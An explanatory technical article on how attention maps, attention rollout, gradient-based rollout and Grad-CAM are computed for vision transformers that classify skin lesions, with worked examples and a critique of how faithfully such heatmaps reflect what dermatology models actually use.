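# Attention maps and Grad-CAM for vision transformers in dermatology, and how far to trust them

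## What a skin-image classifier does and what a heatmap claims about it

A skin-image classifier is a model that takes a picture of skin and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and nevus (the common mole). Developers train these models on thousands of pictures with known diagnoses. Many of the pictures come from dermoscopy, which is photography of a lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens. The probabilities come with no explanation, so researchers often print a heatmap, also called a saliency map, beside them. This is a coloured overlay that assigns each region of the picture a degree of importance.

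Several methods produce heatmaps. An attention map uses weights that the model computes as it processes the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a diagnosis changes in response to small changes inside the model. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among image regions. These methods compute different quantities, but their overlays look much alike, and readers can easily take any of them as a picture of "where the model looked". What that phrase could mean depends on what the model does with the image.

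### From pixels to a diagnosis

Most of the models discussed here are vision transformers (ViTs). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the transformer, a design from language processing, and fed it pieces of images instead of words.

Software shrinks a dermoscopy image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares 16 pixels on a side, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, the patch token, which represents the patch inside the model. The token has 768 entries in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. The model adds a learned vector to each patch token to mark the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token starts out the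 same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base and 24 in ViT-Large. Each layer first lets the tokens exchange information, which is the attention step, and then reworks each token separately with a small neural network. In the attention step the layer computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it multiplies the class token's query with the key of each of the 197 tokens, divides the results by √d (d is the length of these vectors), and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The class token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The same happens for every other token, so the whole step fits in one line, with Q, K and V for the stacked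 queries, keys and values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),  output = AV

The attention matrix A is a 197 by 197 table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j's content in the output for token i. The layer adds this output to token i's existing vector, so the result combines earlier content with new.

Each layer runs this step several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own queries, keys and values. ViT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single image produces 384 tables of attention weights. No single table represents all of the model's attention, so anyone who draws an attention map has to choose one or combine several. A weight determines only how much of a value vector is passed on, not what the vector contains or whether later layers use it.

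After the last layer, the classifier takes the class token and computes one number per diagnosis from it, the class score or logit. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(melanoma) = exp(s_melanoma) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over all diagnoses k

The melanoma probability therefore depends on every score in the list. It can fall when the nevus score rises and the melanoma score stays the same, so a heatmap for the melanoma score may differ from one for the melanoma probability.

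The older design, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides small filters across the picture, so its early units respond only to a small neighbourhood. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that every CNN layer has this locality built in, whereas a ViT's attention layers span the whole image. They measured the distance between tokens that exchange information and found that some heads covered most of the image even in the lowest layers. By the last layer, the token from the lower left corner may therefore hold a good deal of information about the centre. A heatmap that shows this token's importance at the lower left corner is based on the assumption that the token still mainly represents that corner.

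### The images and the models

Much of the research uses HAM10000. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 dermoscopic images from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The seven diagnostic classes are very uneven in size, with 6,705 images of nevi, 1,113 of melanomas and only 115 of dermatofibromas. Pathology confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses, and the rest relied on follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy of the living skin.

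Some features of the dataset affect how to read a heatmap. The lesion is usually in the centre of the frame. Tschandl and colleagues deliberately left hairs in, and the Australian pictures often show sun-damaged skin around the lesion. *Multi-class Skin Cancer Classification Architecture Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) gives the size of the commonly circulated images as 600 by 450 pixels. If software resizes the whole image to 224 by 224 pixels, each patch covers about 43 by 32 pixels of the original. A map built from patch tokens has 196 cells, and the smooth contours in published figures come from interpolation between them.

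HAM10000 is part of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public ISIC archive, which later studies also use directly. Other datasets contain clinical photographs, taken with an ordinary camera or phone without a dermoscopy lens. One of these, Fitzpatrick17k, labels images by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale based on how skin responds to the sun. HAM10000 records age, sex and body site, but not skin type. This omission matters because audits have found that classifiers perform systematically worse on some skin types than on others, as *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) recounts. A heatmap method checked only on fair skin may behave differently on darker skin.

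PanDerm, the best-known model made for dermatology, is a ViT-Large with the 224-pixel input and 16-pixel patches described above. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, trained it on 2,149,706 unlabelled images: crops from total-body photographs, microscope images of biopsies, clinical photographs and dermoscopic images. It learned to predict hidden patches from visible ones. For most diagnostic tasks, the team then left the model unchanged and fitted a linear classifier on top. They report stable accuracy across skin tones but acknowledge that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure of bias. In their two total-body cohorts, about 95% or more of participants had European ancestry.

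The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a test on 1,117 deliberately difficult cases. Using dermoscopic images alone, PanDerm reached 72.2% accuracy over nine diagnostic categories. The 652 participating physicians averaged 65.9%, those with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience averaged 74.2%, and an older CNN reached 56.7%. A model at PanDerm's level is accurate enough for clinicians to take seriously, but it makes enough errors that they need some way to tell when it is wrong.

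DINOv3 is a general-purpose alternative, trained mainly on 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts and then compressed into smaller ViTs that other groups can run (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). It also has four "register" tokens, extra vectors without a patch, so a 224-pixel image yields 201 tokens, and anyone drawing a map must drop the ones that have no patch. The training runs add some direct evidence on locality. As training went on, patch tokens grew more similar to the class token and less tied to their own positions, and Siméoni and colleagues had to add a training phase to restore the local detail.

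Specialised training does not guarantee an advantage. *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology* (Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran, 2026) compared ten foundation models, without retraining them, on 12,345 dermoscopic images with 40 lesion subtypes. The general-purpose DINOv3 scored 66.8% (weighted F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), while the dermatology-specific PanDerm scored 64.1% in its Base version and only 36.7% in its Large version. The last figure is hard to reconcile with PanDerm's results elsewhere and may reflect a problem with how the benchmark extracted the features. Some models in the benchmark pass their class token to the classifier, while others pass an average of all their tokens. When the classifier uses an average, a map of the class token's attention describes a token that plays little or no direct part in the answer.

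More recent models take images and answer in text. Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one for dermatology in *DermoGPT*, as did Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *SkinFlow*. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* tested three general commercial models through their public interfaces. Outsiders cannot produce attention maps or Grad-CAM heatmaps through an interface that returns only text, because it does not provide attention weights or gradients.

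### Where, why and what if

Someone who sees a red area over a mole may want to know where the lesion is, what moved the melanoma score, or whether the diagnosis would change if that area looked different. A dermatologist can locate the lesion without a classifier. Dermatological knowledge can't reveal what moved the score, because that is a fact about the model. Testing whether the diagnosis would change requires replacing the area in the image, and the result depends on what replaces it. An area can also move the score without changing the diagnosis.

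Papers easily go from showing where a heatmap is hottest to claiming what influences the network. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports Grad-CAM maps for a network that outlines lesions. The hottest point of the map lay inside the lesion in 510 of 519 images (98.27%), and the paper takes this as evidence that hair, gel and ruler marks do not influence the network. That conclusion seems premature, because the measure ignores the rest of the map. In sets such as HAM10000, where the lesion is mostly central, a fixed dot in the middle of every image would also score well.

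An invented case shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a clinic marks suspicious moles with a purple pen before photographing them, and a classifier with only two diagnoses learns to associate purple ink with melanoma. For a new picture, it computes a melanoma score of 2.5 and a nevus score of 0.5, which gives a melanoma probability of 88%. Replacing the ink with clean skin lowers the melanoma score to 0.1 and the probability to 40%, which changes the diagnosis to nevus. Replacing the mole but keeping the ink lowers the score only to 2.3 and the probability to 86%. Suppose also that a heatmap for the original picture highlights the mole in red.

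This map is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A heatmap is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones that influence the output. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct. A map that marked the ink would look wrong to most dermatologists, but it would be far more useful than this one.

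Suppose the same person then asks for the heatmap for nevus and gets an identical picture. The map is then not class-specific, so it cannot explain why the model preferred melanoma to nevus. Raw attention weights always have this limitation because the formula for A does not include a diagnosis. Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of one chosen class, and *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) applies it to a ViT. A class-specific map is still not necessarily faithful.

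Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but their guidelines also apply to heatmaps. People can judge only a map's plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the map. Their objection to human-provided labels applies to lesion outlines as well, since these show what the model *should* use. They treat a heatmap as a claim about relevance that can be tested by erasing the parts it marks as relevant and watching the output. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask instead how faithful each one is.

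Even with better methods, a heatmap will still give each image region one number, which suits a model in which regions contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence as an assumption behind heatmaps but decline to endorse it. Asymmetry, one of the standard warning signs of melanoma, is an obvious exception because it depends on how the two halves of a lesion compare.

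### What people use the maps for

Authors present heatmaps to clinicians as a reason to trust the model. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps centred on the lesion and concludes that this "builds confidence in the model's decisions". That model receives a cut-out of the lesion as a second input, so its design partly explains why the maps centre there. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* (2026) proposes its maps as decision support that could reduce unnecessary biopsies, and cites a figure of 92.3% for correct predictions with attention on clinically relevant features. This figure again measures plausibility, because it is based on agreement with clinical criteria.

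Developers use the maps to look for errors and shortcuts, which are cues such as the purple ink that predict the label but aren't part of the disease. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines a misclassified blood cell, finds strong activation around the nucleus, and infers that the model misread the nucleus's shape and granularity. The map can at best show that the area around the nucleus influenced the prediction, and the rest is the researchers' interpretation. An unfaithful map does more harm in a search for shortcuts, because a developer who sees the mole highlighted in red will stop looking for the ink.

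*Explainable AI in Dermatology*, by Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues, lists four skin-imaging platforms or prototypes that display heatmaps, including SkinDoc, which addresses patients directly. It notes that for another, Moleanalyzer Pro, validation of the diagnostic AI is public, but there is little public detail on validation of the explanations. Research papers also leave out details. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs, and most do not fully explain how they adapted a method designed for CNNs, so readers often cannot tell which computation produced the heatmap.

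## Making an attention map

An attention map reduces a model's many tables of attention weights to one number per patch. The common methods differ in which tables they use and how they combine them, and their maps can differ on whether a region matters at all.

### The last layer alone

The simplest recipe uses only the last layer, because the classifier computes its answer from the class token that leaves this layer. In each head's table, the class token's row holds 197 weights. The recipe averages that row over the H heads:

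m_j = (1/H) Σ_h A_h[class, j]

It then drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in the 14 × 14 grid of patches, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it. Some papers show a single head instead. Heads in the same layer can produce very different maps, so the fact that one head's map covers the lesion is not a good enough reason to choose it.

The colouring can also mislead, because plotting software usually stretches the values to fill the whole colour scale. An even row would give each of the 197 tokens a weight of 1/197, or about 0.005. If the real weights run from 0.0049 to 0.0053, the map will still run from deep blue to bright red. Printing the range of the raw weights beside the map would solve this.

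A more serious problem is that a patch token in the last layer no longer represents only its own patch. For example, an invented model might have two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token, a token for a patch of lesion and a token for a patch of ink. Each row of this table gives one token's attention weights over the three tokens.

| Receiving token | From class | From lesion | From ink |
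|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, lesion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, ink | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, class | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Last-layer attention uses only the bottom row, which gives the lesion a weight of 0.8 and the ink 0. This makes the ink look irrelevant, even though the lesion token gave it a weight of 0.5 in layer 1 and carried information about it to the class token in layer 2.

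### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such indirect routes. Their method first averages the heads in each layer. It then allows for the fact that a layer adds its output to each token's existing vector, by averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Finally it multiplies the layers together:

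Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I,  rollout = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The map is the class token's row of the product. In the example, averaging with the identity matrix changes the class token's row in layer 1 to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the lesion token's row to (0, 0.75, 0.25). In layer 2, the class token's row becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0).

The matrix product adds up the contributions of every path from an input token to the final class token, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows by writing the paths out. Ink has one path that goes directly into the class token in layer 1 and stays there, which contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its other path goes through the lesion token and contributes 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the total for ink is 0.16. The total for the lesion is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.48. The remaining 0.36 belongs to the class token's own starting vector, which is the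 same for every image and is left out of the map. Ink therefore makes up 0.16 / 0.64, or a quarter, of what the map shows.

That quarter depends on the split between new and existing content, which is set as equal by convention but varies with the layer and the image in a real model. If attention supplied 80% of each token's new vector and the existing content 20%, ink would make up 36% of the map, compared with 17% if the shares were reversed.

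Abnar and Zuidema tested their method, rollout, on language models. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which judged whether film reviews were positive, they compared the maps with gradients instead. Rollout again did better than last-layer attention, but its correlation was only 0.13, against 0.09, which makes it close to useless by this measure.

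The same paper offers an alternative, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could pass from each input to the class token. In the example, flow gives the lesion 0.70 and the ink 0.35. It matched the blanking test about as well as rollout did, but it is much slower to compute, and rollout is the method that spread to images. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that the original ViT paper already used rollout. Their formula uses I + A instead of half of each, which only doubles every layer's matrix, so the map looks the same after rescaling.

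### What the weights leave out

Rollout corrects for mixing between tokens, but it still uses only attention weights. Chefer and colleagues call this reduction "myopic", and they have a good case.

The attention weights omit the value vectors, which hold the content that each token passes on. Suppose patch A has a weight of 0.8 and patch B has a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, A's value vector would raise the melanoma score by 0.2 and B's would raise it by 6. A therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and B contributes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. An attention map would show A as eight times as important, although B contributes almost four times as much.

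They also omit the feed-forward layers, the small neural networks that modify each token after every exchange. These layers could erase or amplify the information about the ink in the lesion token, and rollout would still give the ink 0.16.

Softmax also produces only positive weights, so a patch that lowers the melanoma score looks the same as one that raises it. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout adds these opposing contributions together when they should cancel out. Finally, rollout is no more class-specific than the raw weights, so each image gets the same map for the melanoma and nevus scores.

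These omissions matter for how authors present the maps. *A comprehensive self-attention melanoma analysis using reliable transformers and explainable AI* trains a ViT on a public set of 10,000 dermoscopic images, about half of them melanomas. It reports that maps from rollout and a second method confirmed the model's focus on irregular borders, asymmetry and varied colour. Rollout can't confirm this, because a high value at the border is compatible with the border raising the melanoma score, lowering it or having no effect. A map with one number per patch can't show asymmetry in any case. The paper also contrasts its attention methods with "post-hoc" ones such as Grad-CAM, but rollout is also post hoc, as Abnar and Zuidema say.

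### Gradient attention rollout

To get a map for one diagnosis, a method has to use the score for that diagnosis. Gradient attention rollout does so in four steps:

1. Run the image through the model and keep every attention table.
2. Choose a diagnosis and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads.
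4. Add the identity matrix in each layer, multiply the layers together, and take the class token's row.

In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and ⁺ for setting negative numbers to zero:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,  R = (I + Ā_L) × … × (I + Ā_1)

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) give this rule in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* for models that use only self-attention, including the standard ViT. They write it as an update, R ← R + ĀR, starting from the identity matrix. Multiplying out the updates gives the product above.

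The gradient includes much of the information that plain attention omits. Within one head, the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight from token j to token i is g_i · v_j, where v_j is the value vector of token j and g_i measures how sensitive the score is to the attention output for token i. The gradient therefore depends on the value vector and, through g_i, on the later feed-forward layers.

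In the three-token example, suppose the gradients for melanoma are 0.5 for the class token's weight on the lesion in both layers and on the ink in layer 1. For the lesion token, they are 0.2 for its weight on itself and 0.8 for its weight on the ink. All other gradients are zero. For nevus, suppose the lesion gradients are the same and the ink gradients are negative.

| Map | Lesion | Ink |
|---|---|---|
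| Last-layer attention | 0.80 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Gradient attention rollout, melanoma | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Gradient attention rollout, nevus | 0.74 | 0 |

The ink now appears on the melanoma map and disappears from the nevus map. It has a value of zero for nevus even though it lowers the nevus score, because the method discards every negative product. A region that counts against a diagnosis therefore looks the same as one that has no effect. Showing evidence against a diagnosis requires keeping the negative products and displaying them in another colour.

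The multiplication in step 4 is also hard to justify strictly. The gradient of a layer 1 weight already includes the effect of every later layer, so multiplying by the later matrices counts those layers twice. The numbers can therefore rank patches, but they don't add up to the melanoma score, and 0.26 doesn't mean the ink supplied 26% of it.

The same team's 2020 method replaces the raw weight A with a relevance value from layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure assigns one unit of relevance to the chosen diagnosis and divides it backwards through every layer in proportion to what each part contributed. The 2021 version drops this step and is much easier to program. When the team tested the 2020 method using only the last layer, agreement with the outlines of objects in everyday photographs fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.3% of pixels. Most of the benefit here seems to come from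 the gradients and relevance values, and multiplying the layers adds a little. However, agreement with outlines measures plausibility. The team also ran tests that remove pixels, a type of test discussed below.

### Bright spots on empty skin

Attention maps from large ViTs often show a few intense spots in the background, far from any object. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab, Mairal and Bojanowski, 2023) traced these spots to a small share of patch tokens, around 2% in the model studied most closely, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens appeared in large models after long training, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

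To find out what the tokens held, the team trained simple classifiers on individual token vectors. The long vectors were worse than ordinary ones for recovering a patch's position or pixels, but better for identifying what the whole image showed. The team concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A hot spot on such a patch therefore marks where the model stored information, which may have come from anywhere in the image.

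To remedy this, they added spare tokens, called registers, to the model and trained it with them from the start. The long vectors then disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became much smoother. The register tokens in DINOv3 serve this purpose.

Registers improve the appearance of a last-layer map more than its content. Information that reaches the class token through a register originally came from patches, but a last-layer map loses it when the software drops the register columns. Rollout can trace this information back to the patches if the software keeps the registers in the matrices during the multiplication and drops them only at the end.

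In dermoscopy, storage would most likely occur in the plain skin around the lesion and the black corners of the frame. A hot spot in a corner is ambiguous, because it could also mean that the model has learned a shortcut. For a model without registers, a developer can compute the length of each patch token's vector and check whether the hot spots fall on unusually long ones. If they do, the map alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the developer will need to alter the corner and check whether the score changes.

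### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing had argued about attention maps before ViTs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights over the words in trained text classifiers and recomputed the prediction, which often hardly changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost the same, and often found them. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it.

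Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped in substitute weights without changing the rest of the network, so the weights came from no trained model. They instead trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They then froze the weights from both kinds of model and used them in a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this classifier more than the new ones did, which suggests that attention had captured something real about which words mattered. They also retrained models with equal weights on every word. On some datasets accuracy barely fell, so attention contributed little there and those datasets could not be used to test whether it explains predictions.

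Not all of this transfers to skin images. The disputed models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer near the end. A ViT uses attention in every layer, so shuffling all of it would probably ruin the prediction and show little about the map. Shuffling only the class token's row in the last layer is closer to the original test. But patches within one lesion are often similar, so swapping their weights might not change the score even when the map is right about the region. Moving weight from the lesion to the ink would be more informative.

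The demand behind Jain and Wallace's test does transfer. A clinician who sees the mole highlighted in red wants to know whether it influenced this prediction. If the model would give the same answer with its attention weight on the ink instead, the clinician can't tell from the map. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that one prediction can have several valid explanations, but that is little help to a clinician who has been shown only one.

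*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls the distinction between attention as mechanism and attention as explanation an active research question. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) cites the view that attention can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, and adds that a map that isn't strictly faithful may still be valuable to users. The value of such a map seems doubtful in a clinic, as the purple ink case suggests.

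### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods keep the general idea of rollout and change how it treats heads, layers or existing content.

Ayyar and colleagues object to averaging the heads, because a head with a flat map dilutes one with a sharp map. Their method runs a separate rollout for each head. It then keeps only the values a chosen number of standard deviations above that head's mean, and combines the results, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version first multiplies the attention weights by class gradients. The maps are sparse and easy to read. On photographs of Mexican buildings, they matched where people had looked better than rollout did, and the paper also reports better scores on tests that remove patches.

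This method calls for caution because the separate rollouts link head 3 of one layer to head 3 of the next, but the model mixes the output of all heads between layers, so heads with the same number have no special connection. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that an analysis of single heads must account for this mixing. The threshold is also a concern because it removes weak signals completely, so a faint but real contribution from a ruler at the edge of the picture would be lost.

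In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) weight each head by the size of its gradients and skip the early layers, which they consider noisy. They add the layers together instead of multiplying them, because multiplying many small numbers makes the signal fade. But in the three-token example, the ink reached the class token partly through the lesion token, and only multiplying the layers captures that path. If the method skips layer 1 and uses the class token's row from layer 2, the ink is back at zero.

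FocusViT chooses its starting layer by trying different ones and keeping the one that scores best on a faithfulness test with validation images, so anyone who uses it should judge the finished maps with a different test. Its formulas use the gradient of the loss, the error measure that training minimises, whereas the paper's summary refers to class scores. The loss normally falls as the score for the correct class rises, so the two gradients normally have opposite signs, and a programmer who follows the formulas literally may highlight the evidence against the diagnosis. The experiments used images of flowers, pets, dogs, everyday objects and indoor scenes, but no medical images.

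*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed split between new and existing content with one calculated for each layer and image. Its method, GradSkip, multiplies activations by gradients on both routes and uses the results to divide the relevance between them. Measuring the split is sensible, since changing it in the example substantially changed the ink's share. GradSkip also gives more weight to heads that have strong gradients and concentrate their attention on few tokens. The user still has to choose a threshold and the balance between these criteria. One of the test sets contains microscope images of blood cells, which are closer to dermatology than dogs and flowers but still very different from a dermoscopic image of a mole.

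### Heatmaps for models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token has its own row of attention weights over everything before it, including the tokens that represent the image. The map is drawn from these rows because the model has no single class token.

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew such maps for MedGemma-4B, a medical model whose language part has 34 layers. They averaged the attention weights over the heads and kept only the weights on image tokens. They then averaged these weights over either the tokens that spell the diagnosis or the whole answer, which gave two kinds of map. The software then arranges the numbers in a grid and enlarges it, as for a ViT.

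The map for the diagnosis averages over all the tokens in its name. Once the model has written "basal", the words "cell carcinoma" follow almost automatically, so the average includes tokens that involved hardly any choice. A map for the first token alone might be more useful.

When Wang and colleagues asked directly for a diagnosis on Fitzpatrick17k photographs, only 2.85% of the attention went to the image, so the discarded text weights made up nearly all of the attention. After the colours are stretched, a heatmap made from 2.85% of the attention looks as vivid as one made from 50%, so authors should print the image's share with the map.

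A low share of attention on the image doesn't prove that the model ignored it, because a vector with a small weight can still decide the output. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by covering the lesion in 200 images. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. When prompted to describe the visible lesion before deciding, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases, up from 12%. On uncovered images, the same prompt raised the image's share of attention to 3.98% and accuracy from 16.7% to 24.8%.

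The example heatmaps also became more concentrated on the lesion with the new prompt. The extra attention may not have caused the better answers, because asking the model to describe a lesion also makes it easier for the model to report that none is visible. The paper acknowledges that showing a causal role for the image would take further controlled interventions.

Rollout and its gradient version can also be used here, with some adjustments. Each token in the language part can use only the tokens before it, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout then favours tokens near the start, where many prompts place the image. The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues covers models that combine images and text, and it needs only the update rule given above if the model processes both in one sequence. But MedGemma's image tokens have already exchanged information with each other in a separate vision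 encoder. A map that stops at those tokens has the same weakness as last-layer attention in a ViT, because if the encoder mixed information about ink into a lesion token, the map will show that information as lesion.

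## Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

Grad-CAM produces a class-specific map by combining the numbers that pass between layers with the gradient of one class score. It does not read the attention weights. Its inventors designed it for CNNs, so a programmer has to make several choices to run it on a ViT, and these choices can change which region looks important.

### The original procedure

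A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids. Each grid, called a channel or feature map, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel a weight for the chosen class and add the channels up:

1. Run the image through the model and keep the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score, before the softmax, with respect to every number in those channels.
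3. Average the gradients of each channel over all positions. This gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the results, and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU function).
5. Enlarge the small map to the size of the picture by interpolation.

With A_k(i, j) for the value of channel k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and s for the class score, steps 3 and 4 are:

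α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i, j),  map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The older alternative covers one area of the picture at a time and reruns the model for each. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got similar maps from both methods, but Grad-CAM needed a tiny fraction of the computation. They chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and still record where those parts are. When they used earlier layers, the maps located objects progressively worse.

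The Grad-CAM paper justifies the ReLU in step 4 in a similar way. Removing it raised the error in locating objects in everyday photographs from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but it supports only the map's plausibility. Setting negative values to zero also hides every region that lowers the melanoma score, as it does in gradient attention rollout.

The score in step 2 can be any output that has a gradient. A developer who wants to know why the model scored melanoma above nevus can use the melanoma score minus the nevus score. In a model with only these two diagnoses, using the melanoma probability p instead gives the same map multiplied by p(1 − p), so the raw values shrink as p approaches 0 or 1.

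### From tokens to a grid

A ViT-Base layer outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers each instead of feature maps. The usual adaptation treats each of the 768 entries as a channel. The software drops the class token and any registers, then arranges the other 196 tokens row by row in their 14 × 14 grid. Entry k of every patch token together forms the feature map for channel k, and the calculation continues from step 3 as it would for a convolutional layer.

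*Explainable AI to unveil cellular autophagy dynamics* (Presacan, Hernández Mesa and colleagues, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to a ViT that classifies microscope images of fruit fly cells. The model uses larger patches and has 50 tokens, which leaves a 7 × 7 grid with 768 channels after the class token is removed.

The reshaping is easy, but the values in the grid differ from those in a CNN. Selvaraju and colleagues take a CNN's channels after a ReLU, so every value is zero or positive, and zero means that the pattern is absent. Token entries in a ViT can be negative, and zero has no such meaning. When a patch has a negative entry in a channel with a negative weight, the product is positive. Plain skin could therefore turn red on a melanoma map because it has an unusually low value in a channel that counts against melanoma. This follows from the formula, but few readers would guess it from the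 map.

### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM fails on many ViTs when it is applied to the output of the last layer, the obvious choice. The tokens exchange no information after that layer, and the classifier uses only the class token. Changing a patch token there cannot change the melanoma score, so its gradient is zero. This makes all the channel weights zero and the map blank.

Presacan and colleagues ran into this problem and applied Grad-CAM at an earlier point, which they identify as "layer_11.ln_1". The software counts layers from zero, so this is the normalisation step at the start of the twelfth and last layer, just before the final attention step. At that point the patch tokens can still influence the class token, so they receive a gradient.

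In *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images*, Sonuç, Saihood and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-Base on HAM10000 and computed Grad-CAM from the output of the last layer, without the class token. They do not specify whether the classifier receives the class token or an average of the patch tokens. Their choice of layer works with an average, but if the classifier receives the class token, the patch tokens at that point would have no gradient, and the published maps could not have come from the procedure as described. The 2026 review of 175 papers mentioned earlier found that such omissions are common.

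If the classifier averages the patch tokens, every patch receives a gradient at the last layer. The standard Swin transformer averages its final tokens and has no class token. It keeps its tokens in a spatial grid and merges neighbouring patches between its four stages, so the grid shrinks as it does in a CNN, reaching 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel image. Grad-CAM can use this final grid directly, but the map has only 49 cells, compared with 196 for a ViT with 16-pixel patches.

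A paper on vision transformers may show heatmaps only from a CNN. In *Skin cancer classification using vision transformers and explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), Dagnaw, El Mouhtadi and Mustapha trained two ViTs, three Swin transformers and five CNNs to separate benign from malignant lesions. They made heatmaps only for ResNet50, a CNN, partly because it had the highest accuracy, at 88.8% against 88.6% for the ViTs. These heatmaps therefore provide no evidence about what a transformer relied on.

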